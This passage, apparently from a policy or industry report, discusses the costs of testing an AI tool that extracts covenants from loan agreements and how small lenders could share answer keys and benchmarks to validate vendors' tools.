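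The lender also needs test cases that it hasn't used to adjust its prompts. The two agreements that an analyst extracts from scratch each month provide 24 such cases a year.

### Whether small firms can afford it

Testing the covenant tool costs about $54,000 before launch. The tool saves around $170 per agreement after the cost of reviews, corrections and computing, so the lender has to process about 310 agreements to recover the cost of testing. That takes just over six months, or somewhat longer with the cost of monitoring included. A lender with 40 agreements a year would need almost eight years, by which time the vendor would have replaced the model many times.

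The OCC (2025) told community banks that its guidance does not require annual model validation, and that it will not criticize them solely for how often or how thoroughly they validate if their choice was reasonable given their risks. But a missed breach costs a small lender as much as a large one, and the small lender may have fewer other loans to absorb the loss.

A small lender can do part of the work cheaply by having a person check every field and also extract the first ten agreements by hand. If the 80 critical fields in those agreements contain no errors after review, the error rate is probably below 4%. That isn't enough to show that the 1% tolerance is met, but the test would expose a tool with an error rate as high as CorpFin's 27% almost at once.

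Firms can share the answer key, which is the expensive part of a test. Building and checking the 120 tasks in *FinEvo-Bench* took about 1,200 hours, or $120,000 at $100 an hour, which is far too much for a small firm but modest for an industry association. Vals AI already sells a set of 340 CorpFin questions from 17 agreements. Ten small lenders could also build the covenant test if each prepared six agreements, at about $3,900 each. Firms could avoid confidentiality problems by using the credit agreements that many listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Guidance that accepts outside validation leaves room for one group to test a vendor's tool for many banks.

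As with public benchmarks, the lenders would have to keep most of the questions private and replace some each year. The group should also be independent of the vendors, because companies' products often win the companies' own tests. A shared test can't measure how many errors a particular lender's reviewers miss or how well the tool handles that lender's old scanned files. Each lender would still have to plant errors and temporarily run the tool alongside its staff, but with 40 agreements a year this would take one analyst a few weeks.
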